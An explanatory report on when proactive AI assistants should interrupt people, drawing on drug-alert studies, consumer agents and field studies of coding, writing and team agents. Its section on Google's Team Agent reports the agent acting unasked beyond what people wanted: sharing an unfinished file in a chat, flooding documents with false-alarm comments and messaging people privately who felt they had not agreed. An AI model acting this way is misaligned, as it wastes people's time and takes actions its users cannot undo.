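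Users never received the part of Lumiere that decided when to offer help, although this history is sometimes told as if they had rejected it. Their dislike of the paperclip therefore doesn't show that the timing model would have failed. There is also no evidence that it would have succeeded, since Microsoft did not release a version that differed only in how it timed its tips.

Microsoft now advises designers of AI systems to time actions and interruptions according to the user's current task and environment. Horvitz and Iqbal, whose timing research appears in earlier sections, helped write the 2019 guidelines that include this advice. Task and environment are the right considerations, but designers must still work out how to detect the task and how long a message can wait. Under a related guideline, the system should update immediately, or explain the effect, when a user's action will change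 its future behaviour. In the letter example, Word could have followed this guideline by confirming, after the user refused help, that it would not offer again.

### Drug warnings in hospitals

Hospital alerts make a useful comparison because missing one can injure a patient. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. If the order matches a warning rule, a window typically interrupts the doctor, who must change the order or override the warning, often by giving a reason.

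Clinicians override most of these warnings. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found override rates of 49–96% in their review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found almost the same range, 46.2–96.2%, across the 23 studies they reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Reviewers in those studies judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. This range is so wide that an average would be a poor guide to any one hospital.

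The type of warning explains some of the variation. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them, and about half of the overrides were appropriate. For allergy warnings, 92% of overrides were appropriate. For warnings about patients' kidney function, only 12% were, so most of the kidney warnings that clinicians dismissed were right. Both kinds of warning interrupt prescribing, so timing can't easily explain such a large difference. Many allergy warnings concern reactions that are mild, out of date or already known to the doctor.

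An appropriate override also doesn't prove that the warning was a false alarm. A doctor might read that two drugs interact, decide that the patient needs both, and order extra blood tests. The log would record an override, even though the warning had improved the patient's care.

### The harm from ignored warnings

*Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2018) tracked patient outcomes after 2,448 overrides of medication alerts. Reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. There were 2.74 cases of actual or potential harm from the drug per 100 appropriate overrides, compared with 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones.

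Applying these rates to the totals gives about 55 cases after roughly 2,000 appropriate overrides and 74 after 450 inappropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were therefore fewer than a fifth of the total but preceded more than half of the cases. Heeding a warning might not always have prevented the harm, and patients whose doctors override warnings inappropriately may differ in other ways. But the figures are a strong reason not to treat a high override rate as proof that clinicians would be better off without the warnings.

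Suppose clinicians override 95% of a certain type of alert, and one in ten of the orders they do change would have hurt someone. A thousand alerts would then prevent five injuries and, at ten seconds each, take less than three hours of clinicians' time. The alerts seem worth keeping on those figures, but they may not be if they lead clinicians to dismiss more serious alerts unread. A hospital therefore needs to know how each type of alert affects responses to the others, which the override rate for a single type doesn't measure.

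### Fewer, stronger and quieter warnings

One way to reduce the burden is to interrupt only for the more serious warnings. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two academic medical centres in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*. Both used the same information about drug interactions. One interrupted doctors in the same way whatever the severity, while the other had three levels:

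- **Most severe:** The doctor had to give up one of the two drugs.
- **Moderate:** The warning interrupted the order, but the doctor could override it with a reason.
- **Least severe:** The information appeared without interrupting.

Doctors accepted 29% of the interrupting alerts at the centre with severity levels and 10% at the other. They accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the first centre, where they couldn't override them, and 34% at the second. The moderate alerts are therefore a fairer comparison, and doctors accepted 29% of those at the first centre and 10% at the second. The two centres may have differed in other ways, though. The study also counted accepted alerts rather than injuries, so it can't show whether patients came to harm because a less severe warning no longer interrupted anyone.

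*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomized trial in which a stronger warning itself caused harm. The alert almost completely blocked doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, because the combination can cause bleeding. After 111 of 194 alerts (57%), doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 20 of 148 cases (14%) in the control group. But the trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

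The alert succeeded in getting doctors to obey it, but the bad outcomes came from cases in which they had good reason to disregard it.

Quieter warnings have the opposite weakness, which is that people may not notice them. *Impact of Non-interruptive Medication Laboratory Monitoring Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (Lo, Matheny and colleagues, 2009) randomized 22 clinics. In half of them, the prescribing screen displayed a reminder to order blood tests that certain drugs require, without stopping the doctor. Doctors ordered the tests 41% of the time with the reminder and 39% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This casts doubt on the idea that an assistant can always avoid doing harm by showing a notice that doesn't interrupt. The programmers who answered a flashing icon in the study by Fogarty and colleagues knew that a task was waiting, whereas a doctor who doesn't notice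 a line of text has no reason to go back and look for it.

Delaying a drug warning until the doctor is less busy would also be risky. Once the doctor has signed the order, a nurse may give the drug, so a delayed warning may soon be too late. There is more scope to show the warning earlier, for example while the doctor is still choosing between two drugs and hasn't yet told the patient which one to expect.

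### What Muse and Dots send

Consumer assistants in 2026 can comment on far more of a person's life than the paperclip in Word could. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it makes unprompted suggestions based on what it remembers about the user, such as a grocery list drawn from a recipe video they saved. It also keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts them when something changes or it needs approval.

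Dots, OpenAI's rival assistants, look for similar opportunities. In OpenAI's example, the price of a television drops by $300 a few weeks after the user buys one. The dot notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Since 28 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, dots have also been able to text some American subscribers updates that may be relevant to them.

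Pulse, an older OpenAI product, was more predictable. It researched topics overnight and delivered one set of summaries each morning, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*.

| Product | What it sends unasked | How often | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Suggestions, news of changes, requests for approval | No figure in the launch post | Access to each app, approval before sensitive actions, a record of what it has done, deletion of memories |
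| Dots | Warnings, suggestions, text messages | No figure in the release notes | Limits on what it does alone, custom rules, a pause button |
| Pulse | Summaries of chosen or inferred topics | Once a day | Choice of topics, feedback on each summary, an off switch |

Most of the controls for Muse and Dots govern what the assistant may read or do. They protect people from an email sent in error, but they don't let people set when suggestions can arrive or how many can arrive in a day. The pause button described in OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* silences the dot at once, but it presumably also stops work that the user wants finished.

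Requests for approval also interrupt people. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and Meta runs a second agent that checks Muse's internet activity and can also ask for permission. These precautions are reasonable, but someone who gets twenty routine requests a day could start approving them unread, much as clinicians dismiss drug warnings. An important request would then offer little protection. Levels of severity, like those in the study by Paterno and colleagues, might help here too.

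Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, but each member has to create their own, so an employee who never does shouldn't get messages from one.

### Documented complaints

Early reviewers found some of the messages valuable. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes testing a dot for a few days before the public launch. While Shipper was rescheduling a flight, the dot warned that the new time clashed with a meeting request Shipper hadn't yet read. The warning was well timed because it concerned the task Shipper was doing, and an hour later Shipper might already have paid for the flight. Siegler describes useful daily messages, including reminders to answer emails before a deadline, and thinks both Muse and Dots strike a good balance. Both reviewers write about technology regularly and chose to try the products, so they may be more tolerant of interruptions than an ordinary office worker.

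Shipper's complaints were about reliability. The dot dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and often failed to connect to the browser, and Shipper advised most people to wait a week or two before trying it. Bugs like these matter for an assistant that is supposed to speak only when necessary, because if messages sometimes go missing, the user can't take silence as a sign that nothing needs attention and may go back to checking the inbox.

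One user of Apple's Workout Buddy, which talks to people while they exercise, had trouble turning it off. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI and It Needs to Pipe Down*, Selland (2026) recalls hearing an unfamiliar voice offer encouragement through the earphones at the gym. Selland had apparently agreed to the feature by clicking through a screen during a software update. It took several workouts to find the off switch, which was on the watch rather than the phone. Selland then discovered that every type of exercise had its own setting, so switching the voice off for weightlifting left it on for the elliptical trainer.

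This anecdote can't show how many people had the same trouble or how many enjoy the encouragement, but it does describe a specific fault. A designer could fix it by adding one switch for the whole feature next to the separate ones. Better timing would not have helped, because Selland didn't want the voice at any point in the workout.

Pulse had nearly the reverse arrangement. To turn it off, users had to stop all proactive suggestions from using memories, so someone who disliked only the morning summaries also lost personalization elsewhere. They could hide Pulse from new chats instead, but it remained in the sidebar.

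### From a daily batch to the user's own rules

When OpenAI launched Pulse, which delivered one batch each morning, it was already exploring ways to deliver help at suitable moments during the day (*Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025). It later retired the product and directed users to scheduled tasks, which can produce a similar morning briefing if the user asks for one. OpenAI said that proactive features are most useful when they are personalized, lead to action and let the user steer them. It also cited strong engagement with tasks inside Pulse. The company has not published a comparison with other delivery times, so the retirement doesn't show that one morning batch was a bad schedule.

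Users can also write conditions instead of times. In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, a journalist let ChatGPT watch incoming email but told it to interrupt only when a message created an obligation, and to have a draft reply ready. A rule like this filters out newsletters and idle updates, so interruptions are fewer and more relevant, but they can still come at a bad time, such as when the user is halfway through a sentence. Adding "and hold it until I finish what I'm doing, unless it is due within the hour" would turn the rule into bounded deferral, with a limit the user chose.

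## Field studies of proactive assistants for developers and writers

In the controlled studies of AI assistants, people mostly worked in short sessions on tasks that researchers had chosen. In two field studies, people used a proactive assistant on their own work for about a week. Researchers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, chose fixed triggers for the assistant's suggestions to developers. In a Google DeepMind study, writers described when the assistant should step in. Developers opened suggestions most often after a commit, but the study can't show that the timing was the reason they opened them. Writers rated the timing highly but ignored more than half of the suggestions.

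### Three triggers in a code editor

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested an assistant that suggests improvements to code quality. It was part of Fleet, a JetBrains code editor, and three events could trigger it:

- **Ambiguous prompt:** The developer asks the editor's AI to change some code, but the request is vague, such as "make this better", or leaves out necessary details. A language model checks each request and, if it finds a problem, the assistant offers more specific suggestions.
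- **Declined edit:** The developer rejects a change that the AI has proposed. The assistant offers an alternative or explains the original.
- **Commit:** The developer commits some changes, and the assistant offers to review them.

After the first two events, a small banner appeared near the cursor. After a commit, a notice appeared in the upper right corner of the screen. The developer could open the suggestion in a chat panel, dismiss the notice or carry on working.

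The researchers had tried an early version with seven JetBrains developers, who each used it for about an hour on a familiar project while thinking aloud. This version responded after unclear requests and after declined edits, and it opened the chat panel without asking. The developers found this intrusive, so the researchers added the notices. The developers also wanted help after they had finished a piece of work. One explained, "I separate writing code and optimizing it." Offering help after commits met this request.

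The pilot led the researchers to change the suggestions as well as their timing. Developers preferred several small changes to one large one, and they complained about advice that repeated what they had already tried. The researchers therefore split large changes into smaller ones and gave the assistant the developer's original request. They also created a menu command for requesting improvements at any time, according to *Proactive AI in IDEs* (Kuo, 2025), a thesis on the same project.

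### How developers responded

Fifteen professional developers completed the study in May and June 2025, using the assistant on at least five working days. The researchers logged 229 interventions.

| Trigger | Interventions | Opened | Dismissed or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 155 | 52% | 48% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 35 | 46% | 54% |
| Declined edit | 39 | 31% | 69% |

After a declined edit, developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers. After an ambiguous prompt, they dismissed 23% and ignored 31%.

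Kuo and colleagues conclude that timing is crucial. They argue that a commit is a natural breakpoint, whereas a declined edit comes in the middle of a task. Their figures support this explanation less clearly than they claim. An ambiguous prompt also comes mid-task, yet developers opened suggestions after ambiguous prompts almost as often as those after commits. The difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The argument therefore depends mostly on the 39 offers after declined edits.

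Those offers also had the disadvantage of coming right after the developer had rejected something the AI had written. One participant said this felt "like advertisement". A developer who has decided to write the code by hand might reject the same offer just as firmly ten minutes later.

The content also differed between triggers. After a commit, the assistant reviewed a finished change and gave fairly direct advice. After the other two events, it explored alternatives to something the developer was still working on. The notices also appeared in different places, which may have affected how developers responded. The researchers didn't assign triggers at random, so they can't separate these influences from the effect of timing.

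The study also gave participants a reason to open suggestions. In the setup guide reproduced in Kuo's thesis, the researchers asked them to commit code and use the editor's AI so that suggestions would appear. To earn a $150 gift card or a software subscription, participants had to fill in a short survey about the feature on at least five days. For 15 people, that makes at least 75 surveys, while the engagement rates imply that they opened only about 109 suggestions in total. The surveys may have had little effect, because participants could also report ignoring a suggestion, but some may have opened suggestions to have something to report.

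The rates for each trigger stayed fairly steady over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that developers didn't tire of the suggestions after commits. But the number of active machines fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, so the steady rates could hide a loss of interest. Suppose the eight remaining developers opened 52% of their suggestions, and the ten who had dropped out would have opened only 20%. If each developer had received the same number of suggestions, the rate for the whole group would have been 34%. Still, eight of the 18 participants kept using the feature after the required five days.

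### Why developers accepted some suggestions faster

Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion when the assistant had started the conversation, compared with 101.4 seconds when they had asked for help themselves. Kuo and colleagues describe the suggestions from assistant-started conversations as "well-timed" and see the difference as a sign that these suggestions fitted what developers had in mind.

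This comparison is between unrequested and requested suggestions, so it doesn't show that better timing makes suggestions easier to interpret. It also leaves out every suggestion that developers read and rejected, so the average doesn't include any time they spent working out that a proactive suggestion was wrong.

The requested and proactive suggestions also differed in type. Of the 50 requested ones, 42% were example snippets, which developers had to adapt to their own code. Of the 33 proactive ones, 15% were examples and most were patches that the editor could apply directly. We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that each type takes equally long to judge whether it was requested or proactive. The mix of types alone would then explain both averages only if a patch took about 14 seconds and an example about 222 seconds, which seems too large a gap. If an example takes one minute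 longer than a patch, the mix accounts for about 16 of the 56 seconds between the averages.

Better fit might explain some of the rest, but the problems might also have been easier. Developers often ask for help when they are stuck, and the answer to a hard question takes longer to understand. A review of code they have just written might suggest only a small tidy-up.

The reported p-value of 0.0016 also overstates the certainty of the result. Kuo and colleagues used a test designed for pairs of measurements, such as two times from the same developer on similar suggestions. They had 33 proactive times and 50 requested ones, so they randomly selected 33 of the requested ones to make the groups equal. This doesn't create meaningful pairs, and a different selection could have given a different result. The difference in averages is still large enough to take seriously.

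Fast acceptance isn't necessarily a good outcome, either. Of the 15 participants who completed the study, only four (27%) called the suggestions reliable, and seven (47%) felt comfortable accepting them. Some may have accepted small changes quickly because they could check them at a glance, while others may not have checked them properly. To protect privacy, the researchers didn't collect source code, so they couldn't measure whether the accepted changes improved it. Two-thirds of participants did say the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but one described a useful suggestion that damaged the file when applied, so they had to undo it and copy the code in by hand.

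### How to isolate the effect of timing

The closest field test of timing alone concerns code completions, the short continuations that an editor proposes while someone types. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, analysed data from nine developers over two months, changing the delay in three phases:

| Delay before a suggestion | Suggestions | Accepted | Rejected within 0.3 seconds |
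|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fixed for the day, between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

The adaptive version waited between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds while people wrote code and between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds while they debugged it. Within those limits, it shortened the delay when a developer had recently accepted many suggestions and lengthened it when they had rejected many.

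Acceptance tripled even with a fixed delay, which is good evidence against offering completions after every keystroke. The added benefit of adapting the delay is much less certain. The test gave p = 0.045, but it treated more than 2,000 suggestions from nine people as independent. The phases also ran one after another, so developers may have become better at using the tool. Finally, a delay gives the software more of the line to work from, so its effect may not come from timing alone.

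A cleaner test would randomize the delay, as in the trial suggested for bug reports. After each commit, the JetBrains assistant would announce its review either immediately or ten minutes later, when the developer has probably started something else. The announcement would have the same text and position on the screen in both cases. The researchers would also count reviews that went out of date during the wait.

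Such a test would need about 390 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the engagement rate from 52% to 42%. The total, about 780, is five times the 155 interventions after commits in the five-day study, and repeated reviews from the same developers would raise it further. A second test could delay half of the offers that follow declined edits until the next commit. If developers dismissed the delayed offers as often as the immediate ones, the problem would probably be the offers themselves rather than their timing.

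### Writers who set their own conditions

Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave the choice of moment to the user. They recruited 16 employees of a large software company, all of whom had used AI for writing before. For one week, the participants wrote whatever they liked in a text editor that could contain several AI "partners". To create a partner, a user filled in three main settings:

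- **Role:** what kind of help the partner should give, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument.
- **Event triggers:** a pause of five seconds, the end of a sentence followed by one second without typing, or a selection of text followed by five idle seconds. Users could choose any combination and change the intervals.
- **Contextual heuristic:** a condition, in the user's own words, that must also hold before the partner steps in, such as "when a claim lacks evidence".

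The contextual heuristic limits when an event trigger activates a partner. Suppose a writer has created an evidence partner and pauses after the sentence "Most great tennis players succeed because of how they train." The pause prompts a language model to read the draft, the writer's stated goal and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes. The model compares this context with the heuristics of all the partners that use this trigger, then selects at most two partners. Here it should select the evidence partner, because the claim has no support. If the writer instead pauses after describing one player's training, the trigger should produce nothing.

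A selected partner appears beside the text as a small tag that fades after 15 seconds if the writer ignores it. Clicking the tag opens a suggestion, usually worded as a question, such as which player's routine would illustrate the point. The writer can discuss the suggestion with the partner or ask it to edit the text.

In this user-set schedule, a language model decides whether the writer's condition has been met. The writer can use a condition like "my argument seems one-sided" without turning it into a rule about words or keystrokes. But if a suggestion comes at a bad moment, either the writer chose a poor condition or the model misjudged the draft, and the writer may not know which.

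### What writers chose

Participants created 54 partners, of which 43 offered help with ideas, evidence or reasoning and 11 helped with language. Some participants imagined the finished piece and worked out what expertise it would need. Others, including one who tried to predict where they would struggle, began with their own weaknesses.

They paid more attention to the conditions than to the triggers. For 31 of the 54 partners, they switched on all three triggers and relied on the heuristic to pick out the right moments. The heuristics used three kinds of clue, often in combination:

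| Clue | Share of partners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the draft | 65% | The language is too casual |
| What the writer is doing | 70% | Moving from a list of arguments to a conclusion |
| What the writer may need | 67% | It would help to know what the main character is thinking |

The first kind should be the easiest for a model to judge, because the evidence is in the text. The last requires the model to decide when help would be useful, which the user's condition was supposed to settle. A heuristic like this gives the partner a topic but hardly narrows down when to raise it.

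### How well the plans suited the moment

Even with heuristics limiting their suggestions, the writing partners still offered 1,100 in 66 sessions that lasted 17 minutes on average, or about one a minute. The JetBrains assistant intervened perhaps three to five times a day on each active machine. The published counts cover only the suggestions that appeared, so they don't show how many triggers the heuristics filtered out.

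Writers opened 41.7% of the suggestions, and the rate depended on the trigger:

| Trigger | Suggestions | Opened | Led to a request for AI edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 36% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 44% | 29% |
| Text selection | 145 | 65% | 54% |

Writers who paused were sometimes stuck and sometimes thinking about what to write next. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that an event such as a pause should only prompt the system to assess the situation. Leaving text selected is closer to a request than a pause is, which probably explains the higher rates. As with the JetBrains triggers, the rates may reflect differences in people's needs as well as in timing.

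Suggestions that participants left unopened didn't necessarily bother them. They said they could easily decline by continuing to type, and they liked that the tags were small and faded by themselves. On average, they rated the timeliness of the help at 7.85 out of 10 and its helpfulness at 8.11. These scores are encouraging, but nobody used the same partners without heuristics or with someone else's settings, so the ratings can't show that choosing the conditions improved the timing. Participants may also have forgiven poor timing because the tags were faint.

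The log of suggestions also doesn't record the times when a partner should have appeared but didn't. One participant recalled thinking, "Oh, come on. That was a good time" for one to appear. If a condition is too narrow, the partner doesn't appear, and the writer may never find out what it could have offered.

Suggestions could also arrive too late. The system took less than a second to choose a partner but about eight seconds to write the suggestion. By then, a writer might have finished the next sentence and supplied the missing evidence. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking again, just before delivery, that the suggestion is still relevant.

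Participants used 35 of the 54 partners in only one session and 19 in several. Many partners were specific to one piece of writing, such as one that supplied facts about the Indian market, so using them once doesn't mean the plan had failed. Participants also had to create two partners during a practice session, and some may have had no use for them afterwards. Satisfaction rose by about a third of a point per session, perhaps because people learned to write better conditions or got used to the tool.

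Zhang and colleagues call this kind of planning "necessarily imperfect", since writers can't know in advance what help they will need. They suggest letting writers test a partner on a sample passage before using it. The software could also flag a partner that the writer keeps ignoring or that rarely appears, and suggest a change to its settings.

### What each approach asks of the user

| | Fixed triggers at JetBrains | Conditions set by writers |
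|---|---|---|
| Before work | Nothing beyond switching the feature on | Create partners and describe when each should help |
| During work | Open, dismiss or ignore occasional notices | Open or ignore frequent, fading tags |
| Typical failure | The event occurs but the person doesn't want help | The condition doesn't match a need that arises, or the model misjudges the draft |
| Way to correct it | The designer changes the rule | The user rewrites the condition or switches the partner off |

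A fixed trigger applies the same rule to everyone, though people want different things. One developer wanted a review to run automatically after every commit, while another was annoyed at having to keep dismissing notices. At JetBrains, the trigger for declined edits performed badly throughout the study. If developers could have written their own conditions, those who disliked its offers could have stopped them on the first day.

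But people can't easily write a condition for a problem they don't know they have, such as forgetting to write tests. A trigger that fires after every commit can catch such mistakes. One JetBrains participant had followed a software library's instructions without noticing that loading a file might cause an error, and the assistant pointed this out.

Describing a condition may still be easier than choosing a time. Co-workers who picked times of day for text messages rated those times no better than others, partly because they couldn't predict how busy they would be. A writer who asks for help with unsupported claims doesn't have to predict when the next one will appear. But such a condition may be met at a bad moment, as with the journalist's rule for email.

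Many people may not bother to set conditions for when an assistant acts. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025), 30 people in 14 teams used a shared editor for a week. They could have AI agents carry out tasks automatically, for example when the document was saved or everyone had stopped typing. They set automatic triggers for only 7 of the 67 tasks they created, and mostly preferred to start tasks by hand. One team had an agent work when everyone was offline so that its comments wouldn't interrupt them, and one member liked returning to a summary of recent changes.

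Designers could combine the two approaches by starting with a fixed trigger and letting people narrow it. A developer might receive a review after every commit at first, then add "only if the change affects payments" after a few unwanted reviews. This would take less planning, because the developer would be responding to interruptions they had already experienced. Someone who never added a condition would still get every review, so the original trigger would have to be tolerable by itself.

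## A proactive agent in workplace teams

In a team chat, one setting usually applies to everybody, and a message that helps one person may interrupt the rest. By contrast, a developer who gets too many reviews after commits can narrow the trigger without affecting anyone else. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Team Agent, a proactive agent that more than 20 workplace teams used over five months. Some of its unrequested interventions were valuable. Others wasted people's time, often because the agent misjudged who needed a message or whether anything was wrong. Better timing alone would not have fixed those errors.

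### What the agent could do unasked

Team Agent had its own account and could use a team's chats, documents, code and bug tracker much as a colleague would. People could tag it to make a request. Without a request, it could also:

- file bugs based on a chat discussion
- schedule a meeting if the chat suggested that people needed one
- suggest that a long exchange continue somewhere else
- turn a brainstorming session into a document
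- warn that work was departing from the team's earlier decisions
- message people privately, sometimes about the tone of what they had written

The deployment produced over 41,000 conversational turns. About a quarter of them, more than 11,000, were responses from the agent. These figures don't separate requested replies from unrequested ones, so they don't show how often the agent interrupted anyone.

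The main evidence comes from interviews with 17 people in 11 of the teams. Some had used the agent for a week and others for five months. The researchers chose people with both positive and negative views, so we can't infer what share of users had a given problem. Everyone worked at one large technology company, where people may be unusually willing to experiment with AI. The agent also changed during the five months, so interviewees may have been describing different versions.

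Some of the agent's developers co-wrote the paper. The researchers who ran the interviews did not develop the agent, and they gave the developers only anonymised quotes and final findings. This makes the paper's criticisms easier to trust, though the developers reviewed the paper before publication.

### Acting and interrupting at different times

One interviewee said the agent had added many comments to shared documents because it treated differences between successive versions as contradictions. Developers found the notifications when they came in the next day and left their usual work to deal with them. The interviewee said this "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning".

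The agent's comments may have disturbed nobody until people saw the notifications later. A timing model that only checked whether anyone was busy when the agent posted could have approved every comment. To avoid the problem, the agent would also have to control when the notifications go out, or send fewer of them. For example, 12 separate comments on a document that eight people follow could produce 96 notifications, while a single summary would produce eight.

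Most of these comments were false alarms, unlike the overnight help that participants welcomed in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*. Delivering the comments at a better time would only have changed when people wasted effort on them.

In another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. The vice president didn't handle individual bugs, so the tags wouldn't have been useful at any time. Unlike an assistant for one person, which always has the right recipient, an agent in a team must decide whom to notify before it can decide when.

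The agent could also speak at a moment that suited the conversation but not the person concerned. Someone in a chat asked a colleague how a poster was going. The colleague replied that it looked good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone, and the agent posted a link to the unfinished file. Because the chat was about the poster, a model that looked only for relevance would have rated this an excellent time to speak. Wang and colleagues found that models in the PITCH benchmark usually gave relevance as their reason to speak. The agent could have privately asked the colleague whether to share the link. That would have briefly interrupted one person, whereas posting the link couldn't be undone once the team had opened the file.

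### Replies that discourage colleagues from helping

Some of the harm came from the agent discouraging colleagues from helping one another. One interviewee described a "bystander effect" when the agent responded to a request for help in a chat. Colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem and stayed silent, even if the agent wasn't helping.

A rough calculation shows how much an agent's reply could reduce help from colleagues. Suppose five colleagues each have a 30% chance of answering a question within an hour. The chance that at least one answers is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If a reply from the agent halves each person's chance of answering, the figure falls to 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. The agent would then have to solve the problem about 62% of the time to make up for the help it discouraged.

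Microsoft's *Building Agents for Teams* (2026), a guide for developers, points out that a reply to one person may interrupt five others. It suggests that agents use emoji reactions or threads instead, though these may still interrupt people. In its example, an agent asked for a sales report reacts to the request with an eyes emoji to show that it has seen it, then replaces the emoji with a tick when the report is ready.

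That works because someone has given the agent a task and the symbol accurately shows its progress. Team Agent sometimes added reactions to conversations without being asked. One interviewee said these could "muddle the waters", because colleagues use the same symbols to show that they have noticed something or taken care of it. An agent that reacts to a request for help should therefore make clear whether it is working on the problem, and say so if it gets stuck.

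### Moving a conversation elsewhere

When two people were dominating a 1,500-member channel, the agent suggested that they continue in a side thread, and one interviewee thought it had handled this well. In another chat, it responded to a long back-and-forth by suggesting a meeting, which another interviewee appreciated.

The large channel is a good place for such an intervention because most of the benefit goes to people outside the exchange. If only 5% of the members read each message, for five seconds each, one message takes about six minutes of their combined time, and twenty more would take about two hours. The agent could therefore save time overall even if it left the two people in the middle of their discussion.

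The agent made almost the same suggestion to a group that was having a productive debate. People were adding different points of view, and it offered to arrange a meeting to resolve their disagreement. The interviewee responded, "no, we're doing fine discussing right here in the chat". Closing an unwanted suggestion in a code editor isn't awkward, but another interviewee pointed out that an offer like this creates a social obligation, because colleagues must now turn down a meeting with each other that neither of them wanted.

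Qadri and colleagues argue that the agent could detect patterns such as the number of messages but often misinterpreted their social meaning. The number of messages was mostly what mattered in the large channel, but in the debate the agent needed to recognize whether people were stuck.

This offer would not be a suitable intervention under the definition used by Yang and colleagues, who built the ProACT benchmark for group discussions. They say the agent should speak only if there is evidence in the conversation of a breakdown it can help repair, and stay silent while the group is making progress or solving the problem itself. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, since a useful disagreement and a failing one can look alike for the first few messages. Waiting would often help, because a stuck group will start repeating itself.

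The agent also privately warned someone that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and they were glad of the correction. Such a warning can lose value quickly, because each hour a developer spends building on a wrong assumption may add an hour of work to undo. The warning also interrupted only the person who could act on it. We don't know from the interview what they were doing when it arrived or whether a colleague would soon have noticed the same problem, so we can't tell how much the timing helped.

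At least one of the agent's successes was a response to a request. A technical lead asked for a good design document, and the agent found one that had been lost in a chat for a month, which the lead then approved. This is evidence that the agent is useful as a search tool, but not that unrequested help is useful.

### Finding a breakpoint for a group

Research on breakpoints mostly concerns one person at a time. In *Topic and Prosodic Modeling for Interruption Management in Multi-User Multitasking Communication Interactions*, Peters, Raj and Romigh (2017) studied pairs of people who talked over a radio link to put abstract shapes in the same order, while a computer interrupted them with news about unmanned aircraft. The researchers counted a breakpoint when both had pressed a "Done" button.

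Their model predicted these breakpoints from the sound of the preceding speech, such as its pitch and loudness, with 90% accuracy. Always predicting "no breakpoint" would have been right 59% of the time. This suggests that software can find a good moment to interrupt two people who are finishing a task together. A workplace team has no shared "Done" button, and its members are often working on different things. One developer may have just committed a change while another is halfway through a function.

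Waiting until everyone is free becomes impractical as a team grows. The office administrators in the study by Hudson and colleagues counted as interruptible at 68% of random moments. If each person is free 68% of the time, independently of the others, five people are all free at once only 15% of the time (0.68⁵), and ten people only 2%. The end of a meeting might free several people together, but a message held for the whole group would still often reach its time limit before everyone was free.

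An agent could instead post the message immediately and let each person's software hold the notification until that person reaches a breakpoint. This should work for a message that makes sense by itself, such as a change to the release date. It works less well in a live debate, where someone who sees a remark 20 minutes late may reopen a question that the others have settled. Good moments to contribute to a conversation may not match the breakpoints in anyone's other work.

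A team can also avoid the problem by having the agent notify fewer people. Only the developer who owns a piece of code may need to hear about a bug in it, so the agent can wait for a breakpoint in that person's work without interrupting anyone else. But if the bug could stop tomorrow's release, the whole team may need to know, and the message is probably worth interrupting them.

### Why consent can fail

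Team Agent had several controls, but they mostly limited what it could read and whom it could message privately. The last column of this table compares them with the incidents above.

| Control | Who used it | What it controlled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent form | Each member, before the agent joined | Whether the agent could join the team | When it could speak afterwards |
| List for direct messages | The team | Whom the agent could contact privately first | Comments, tags and messages in shared chats |
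| #NoAgent tag | Anyone who added it to a message, document or bug | Whether the agent could read that item | Anything people forgot to tag |
| File permissions | An administrator and individual members | Which files the agent could open | Whether a file was ready to share |
| Removal from a chat | The team | Whether the agent could take part there | Nothing in that chat, but the team lost its help too |

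One interviewee complained about the agent's private messages and didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive them. Everyone had signed a consent form, and the agent was supposed to send the first message only to people who had agreed. Qadri and colleagues point out that such a control depends on how the administrator sets it up and explains it to the team. It is unclear from the interview whether the list of people who had agreed was wrong or the interviewee had forgotten agreeing. Either way, feeling that they had not agreed made the interviewee less willing to tolerate the agent's mistakes.

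The agent could reduce this problem by explaining in its first private message why it was writing and offering a way to stop further messages. People would then decide once they knew what the messages were like. This wouldn't solve the problem in a shared channel, where one member can't opt out without leaving the channel or removing the agent for everyone. Another interviewee felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us", which suggests that people who sign don't always feel free to refuse.

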